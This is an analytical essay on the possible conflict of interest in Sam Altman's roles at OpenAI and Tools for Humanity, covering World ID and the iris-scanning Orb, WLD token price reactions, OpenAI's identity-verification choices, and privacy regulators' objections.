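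OpenAI could have had a decent technical reason to choose the Orb if it wanted to limit each person to one account. The practical case was much weaker, because World had so few users in North America that a network requiring an Orb scan would have shut out nearly everyone in OpenAI's home market until they found an Orb. Many phones already had Face ID. If OpenAI had required the Orb anyway, it would have greatly helped World recruit users while somewhat hurting its own product, and Altman's roles at both companies would have been hard to ignore.

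OpenAI changed direction before any of this happened. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on productivity and coding, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The following week OpenAI said it would close Sora, its app for making and sharing AI videos. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that OpenAI had hoped Sora would also be the start of a social network, though that network would have been built around AI-made videos rather than a ban on bots.

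In April, *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (Rumage, 2026) described a company refocusing on business tools and a desktop "superapp". OpenAI has not launched a humans-only network, and does not appear to have said whether it paused or cancelled the project. It has most likely shelved it, since a consumer social network is the kind of project Simo was telling people to stop working on. But such a small team would be cheap to keep going quietly.

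### The identity checks OpenAI uses

While Blania was talking about what the companies might do together, OpenAI was using Persona, a company that sells identity verification to many online businesses. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some developers to verify themselves through Persona with a government ID before they could use certain advanced models. It has also used Persona to let adults prove their age if ChatGPT wrongly treats them as minors.

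Persona's checks can establish a person's name or age, which an Orb scan does not, so the two are not straight substitutes. An anonymous credential like World ID is not much help if OpenAI wants to know which developer is misusing a model. But OpenAI's rules for developers also allowed each ID to verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for one person to collect accounts under many names, and World ID exists to prevent the same thing.

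Altman's position at Tools for Humanity evidently did not stop OpenAI from giving this work to another company. This is some evidence against favouritism, but not strong evidence, because few Americans had a World ID in 2025 and OpenAI would have struggled to require one even if Altman had wanted it to.

In spring 2026 OpenAI also joined the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which let people sign in with a phone or computer instead of a password. According to the FIDO Alliance, OpenAI took a seat on the board and said it would work on authentication for AI agents. If an agent booked a flight for someone, for example, the airline would need to know that a real customer had authorised it.

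Replying to the founder of an AI agent company at the OpenAI Forum in 2023, Blania said that World ID could limit how many agents each person deploys. Axios reported that World's April 2026 launch included tools for verifying agents, and that the project was making its protocol open source so that any app could add World ID. OpenAI was not among the partners Axios named.

A passkey does not show that its owner has only one account, so a website could sensibly use both passkeys and World ID. OpenAI's work with FIDO therefore doesn't rule out a later deal with World. That work also gives OpenAI some say over standards that could make World ID easier or harder for other companies to adopt. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used its FIDO board seat to help World.

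## The claim that Altman is behind both a problem and its solution

Elizabeth Renieris, a privacy expert at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told Schwartz in November 2023 that "one Altman entity manufactures a problem, and the other sells a solution". Birchall (2026) similarly wrote in *How to save the internet* of tech firms that created a disease and now sell the cure. According to Biometric Update's *World puzzled by lack of public trust in massive technology corporations*, Altman and Blania "are selling towels" when they should be turning off the hose.

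The claim that Altman is behind both a problem and its solution combines three claims that need different evidence. Altman might profit from harm that OpenAI helps to cause. He might use OpenAI's size to make World ID a standard. And people might distrust World because he helps lead both OpenAI and Tools for Humanity, even if he does nothing wrong.

### Profiting from the harm

According to the argument about profit, better AI makes bots more convincing, so websites need proof that their users are human. Some of these websites choose World ID, and Altman gains if he owns part of Tools for Humanity or holds WLD.

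OpenAI does contribute to the problem. Solon (2025) pointed out in *Sam Altman’s eye-scanning identity tech expands to U.K* that some of the bots and deepfakes that threaten people online are made with OpenAI's tools. When OpenAI released a more realistic image generator in spring 2026, Birchall thought it would "no doubt" expand the market for services like World's.

Altman and his investors make the same connection, but as a selling point. At the "Lift Off" event in April 2026, Altman said the need for World "feels especially strong" because "AI has happened so much faster than I thought". Pantera Capital, which later led the July token sale, included the recording in its podcast episode *Sam Altman*. In the same episode, Pantera's Cosmo Jiang called proof of human a "complementary" technology to what OpenAI was building. Jiang was praising Altman's foresight, but critics could use the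 same word, because selling more of one complementary product raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink.

Jiang also suggested that World could one day generate $50 billion a year in free cash flow, if each person's credential were worth $5 to $10 a year. Even at $10 and with no costs, that would take five billion people, more than the number Jiang said have smartphones, which was about four billion.

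Altman's personal gain is harder to estimate because the size of his stake is not public. But TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now* reported in mid-2025 that he is among the backers and staff who share a quarter of all WLD. TIME valued all the tokens, including the many not yet in circulation, at around $12 billion, so that quarter would have been worth about $3 billion on paper.

The claim's weakest step is that more bots will mean more demand for World ID. In early 2026 Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral. TIME wrote in its AI newsletter that February that this should have vindicated Tools for Humanity but may have exposed the Orb's limitations. Between early 2026 and July, while AI improved quickly, the number of people World had verified rose by only about 1%. Businesses have been more interested. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that in October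 Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital and VanEck, were adopting World ID to keep out bots. Bain Capital's cryptocurrency arm had bought WLD in July, so that firm's adoption of World ID is poor evidence of independent demand.

### Whether the bots would exist without OpenAI

Bots were a serious problem before ChatGPT. Trevor Traina, chief business officer at Tools for Humanity, likes to talk about "the Taylor Swift problem". When tickets for Swift's Eras Tour went on presale in November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ticketmaster received 3.5 billion system requests in a day, and bots took tickets that fans wanted. Ticket bots work by clicking faster than people, so they don't need to be able to hold a conversation.

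Convincing fake people are a newer problem, and OpenAI had more to do with it. ChatGPT set off a race among AI companies, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts its weekly users at 1.2 billion. Blania told TIME that most people, including Silicon Valley investors, had thought his project "stupid or crazy or insane". They began to change their minds after ChatGPT came out.

But shutting down OpenAI now would not end the problem. Google, Anthropic and others sell comparable models, and anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where no company can watch for misuse. Sourcery reported in early 2026 that OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents, had collected more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within months. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator only after the software had spread.

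Altman has used this argument himself. In 2025 he said that AI had "fully defeated" most ways of proving identity online except passwords, and that "some bad actor is going to release" tools for impersonating people. Both quotations come from MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that objects to his biometric solution as much as to the problem. His prediction was reasonable, but it is also convenient for an AI company, since any developer can excuse a release by saying that somebody worse would have done it.

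Rivals also reduce Altman's temptation. Suppose OpenAI dropped a safeguard that stops people using its models to run thousands of fake accounts. Some scammers would switch from downloaded models to OpenAI's, but the total number of fake accounts might hardly change. World would gain few customers, while OpenAI, which is much larger than Tools for Humanity, would face a scandal.

A subtler worry is that Altman might neglect remedies that compete with World ID. *Sam Altman’s World w/ Billy Perrigo*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, asked whether verifying humans is a way to sidestep watermarking, which means hiding a signal in AI-made content so that software can recognise it later. OpenAI does mark its images. It says it attaches a record of their origin, adds a watermark called SynthID and runs a public website where people can check a picture. In June 2026 it also told governments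 that it supports requiring such signals in AI-made audio and video.

These signals are for pictures and sound, so they wouldn't catch a bot posting written comments. World ID can show that a real person owns an account, but that person can still paste in text from ChatGPT. Website operators worried about both fake accounts and fake content would need both kinds of tool, so OpenAI's work on labels takes little business from World.

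No public evidence shows that OpenAI released a model, weakened a safeguard or held back a remedy to help World. Such a motive would be hard to detect from outside, particularly because OpenAI already has commercial reasons to release better models quickly.

Traina denies that there is a conflict. He said in April 2026 that Altman had recognised the problems AI would create and helped develop a solution at the same time, which he called "the absolute opposite" of a conflict, according to Benzinga's *Sam Altman Builds AI Trust Problems and Solutions at Once* (2026). This is a decent answer to anyone who thinks Altman built World as a racket. People usually want companies to deal with the harm they cause, and a factory owner who cleans up the river he polluted deserves some credit. But if the town pays a second company of his for every barrel of waste it removes, he has a reason to be slow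 about fixing the factory, even if he founded that company with good intentions.

### Making World ID the standard

A credential like World ID is hard to get started because websites gain little from accepting one that hardly anyone has, which leaves people with little reason to get it. OpenAI could solve this problem by requiring World ID from even a small share of ChatGPT's users. Other websites would then have a good reason to accept World ID, and competing credentials would struggle. Altman said at "Lift Off" that the goal is to make World ID the "new proof of human for the internet".

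Traina replies that World is an open protocol, which AI companies and other companies can use. Google could accept World ID on the same basis as OpenAI, so OpenAI wouldn't get a private advantage over its competitors. Outside experts can also check the published code for privacy flaws. Tiago Sada told Fortune in October that "everything is open source and auditable", though Birchall had reported Traina's more modest claim that much of the infrastructure is. An auditor would also need to confirm that the Orb in a shop runs the published code.

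Tools for Humanity plans to charge apps for checking users, so a large customer like OpenAI would be valuable to it even if every other company could sign up too. Visa similarly lets any shop accept its cards, and earns fees because so many do. World ID's openness also doesn't show whether OpenAI would have picked it over a government credential if OpenAI's chief executive had no connection to World. A fair comparison would have to come from OpenAI's process for handling conflicts of interest.

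The open-protocol argument would be much stronger if other companies made Orbs. Altman's plan allows for this, according to TIME, and rival Orbs and apps could compete with Tools for Humanity for customers and push its fees down. But a rival's Orb would have to check each new user against the iris codes World already holds, because otherwise someone could enrol once with each manufacturer. The rival would therefore join World's network instead of replacing it, and people who hold WLD could still benefit.

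Control of World is a further difficulty. Traina says World "has to become a decentralised protocol that belongs to everyone", and Altman told TIME it would be bad "if an early crew had a lot of control over the protocol". Tools for Humanity's own 2023 white paper called community governance "perhaps the most formidable challenge of the entire project". TIME also asked Altman why people should believe him, given that OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later restructured to raise money. He answered that people would see the decentralisation continue, a prediction that those deciding now whether to enrol can't check.

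So far OpenAI has done little to steer anyone towards World. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June mentions neither World ID nor proof of personhood, although asking governments to require proof of personhood would have been an effective way to create customers for World. OpenAI says the agenda is not exhaustive. In it, OpenAI does ask for "privacy-preserving age assurance", which World was testing with Tinder in Japan, but World would be one of many companies competing for that business, so the connection is weak at most.

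### How traders see the link

WLD trades around the clock, so its price quickly reflects how traders react to news about Altman. When OpenAI's board fired him on Friday, November 17, 2023, the token fell almost 10%, to below $2. After rebounding almost 40%, it stood at about $2.40 when Schwartz's article came out the following Tuesday. Bitcoin moved by only a few percent over the same days, so a general swing in cryptocurrency prices doesn't explain these moves.

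The recovery was oddly large. A 10% fall followed by a 40% rise leaves the price about 26% above where it started. If traders had cared only about whether Altman kept his job at OpenAI, the token should have ended up roughly where it began. Some probably bought because Altman was in the news, or because the price was already rising.

WLD jumped again in January 2026, after Forbes reported that OpenAI was considering using the Orb for a social network. Biometric Update, citing CoinDesk, put the rise at 27% that week, while other reports ranged from 12% to 40%. The reports probably measured the rise over different hours. The difference matters because a 40% move would be unusual for a small token, while 12% is fairly ordinary.

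Both episodes show what traders believed, or what they thought other traders would believe. They are not evidence that the companies were coordinating. Traders had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's plans, as far as anyone knows, and the social network never appeared.

The January jump shows how Altman could gain without any contract. Someone with $10 million of WLD would have made $2.7 million on paper that week from a report neither company had confirmed. An official announcement from OpenAI might move the price more. Altman told TIME he assumed most holders had already started selling, which he thought was too early, but he did not disclose how much WLD he holds.

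### Distrust without wrongdoing

Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, told Benzinga that Altman's part in creating the problem "is going to make people distrust the solution". Her claim is a prediction about how people will react, so it would hold even if Altman owned nothing in Tools for Humanity and stayed out of every relevant decision at OpenAI. World is unusually vulnerable to such distrust because it asks strangers to let a machine photograph their eyes.

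Blania has partly agreed. In April 2024 he said of the unusual attention his company was getting, "I think it's just because of Sam", PYMNTS reported. But attention is not the same as distrust, and some of it helps the company. Traina was sceptical of the project until a series of long conversations with Altman changed his mind, and the company might have found it harder to attract investors and partners without its famous chairman.

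World has struggled to sign up everyday users, as Axios reported, but Raicu's explanation is only one of several possible ones. People may live far from an Orb, see no use for a World ID, or dislike biometrics no matter who runs the company. Others don't think much about trust. In a Seoul coffee shop, TIME met a 20-year-old student who said he "just came for the money" and had accepted the privacy disclosure without reading it.

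A fairly cheap survey could test Raicu's claim. Researchers would describe World ID to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one of them that OpenAI's chief executive co-founded and chairs the company behind it, and ask everyone whether they would enrol. If the informed group were much less willing, she would be right. Nobody appears to have published such a survey.

Altman and Blania had a good chance to respond to this kind of worry in April 2025, when they spoke at a summit of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). *OpenAI's Altman pitches own product as privacy solution for new AI tools* (Miller and Whitford, 2025) reports that Altman presented World there as an answer to social networks "overrun by bots". He called the concerns about World understandable for a new technology and said people grow more comfortable once they learn what it is for, the IAPP reported.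 He responded to the idea that technology leaders don't take privacy seriously by saying "I am not sure where the perception comes from".

Blania gave the more substantial reply. He said that people who use World ID are "fully anonymous to the platform" and stay anonymous when they move between platforms. If the cryptography works as described, users don't have to trust Altman with their browsing habits, which removes one good reason for distrust. It doesn't answer Raicu's point. In the IAPP's account, neither man addressed whether the head of OpenAI should also chair the company selling the solution.

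Altman has also been inconsistent about what World is for. When TIME asked in 2025 about his old prediction that AI would make it harder for people to trust each other online, he rejected the framing and said he cared more about "the good we can create". A year later he told the "Lift Off" audience that he could no longer tell which comments on Reddit were written by AI. He may have changed his mind as AI improved. But each statement suited one of his roles, the first as chief executive of a company selling AI agents and the second as chairman of one selling proof of humanity.

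Some people outside the company support the idea despite misgivings about who is behind it. Divya Siddarth, founder of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, told TIME that World ID has "some issues" but that "something in this direction is necessary". A Fortune (2024) column anticipated readers' horror at another Silicon Valley scheme but argued that World ID was "probably something we should all get behind". Someone could accept both arguments for proof of personhood and still wish that another company provided it.

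Vulcan Post made the opposite complaint to Raicu's. It accused Altman of ruining his own reputation, and trust in OpenAI along with it, by promoting Worldcoin. ChatGPT's growth since then gives little sign of such damage.

### Objections to the iris scan itself

If Altman resigned as chairman of Tools for Humanity but kept any shares and WLD he holds, he could still profit from OpenAI's decisions. If he sold those too, the complaints about his two roles would mostly disappear, though some people would still associate him with World for years.

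Privacy regulators would have the same objections if Tools for Humanity replaced Altman as chairman. The Spanish and Portuguese authorities acted in 2024 over complaints that the project had collected data from minors, given people too little information and made it impossible to withdraw consent. Blania said the company had since begun checking identity documents and letting people ask for their IDs to be deleted. Hong Kong's regulator went further and called the collection of biometric data "excessive and unnecessary", according to Fox Business' *Sam Altman’s iris-scanning technology launches in US*.

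The dispute in Germany was over deleting iris codes. TIME's reporter found that when a user asks Tools for Humanity to delete an iris code, the copy on the user's phone is deleted, but codes derived from it stay in the system and can still be used to detect a second enrolment. The German regulator ordered the company to let Europeans delete the derived codes too, and the company appealed. Its chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, argued that under that order, someone suspended by a website could delete their data, enrol again and get a second World ID.
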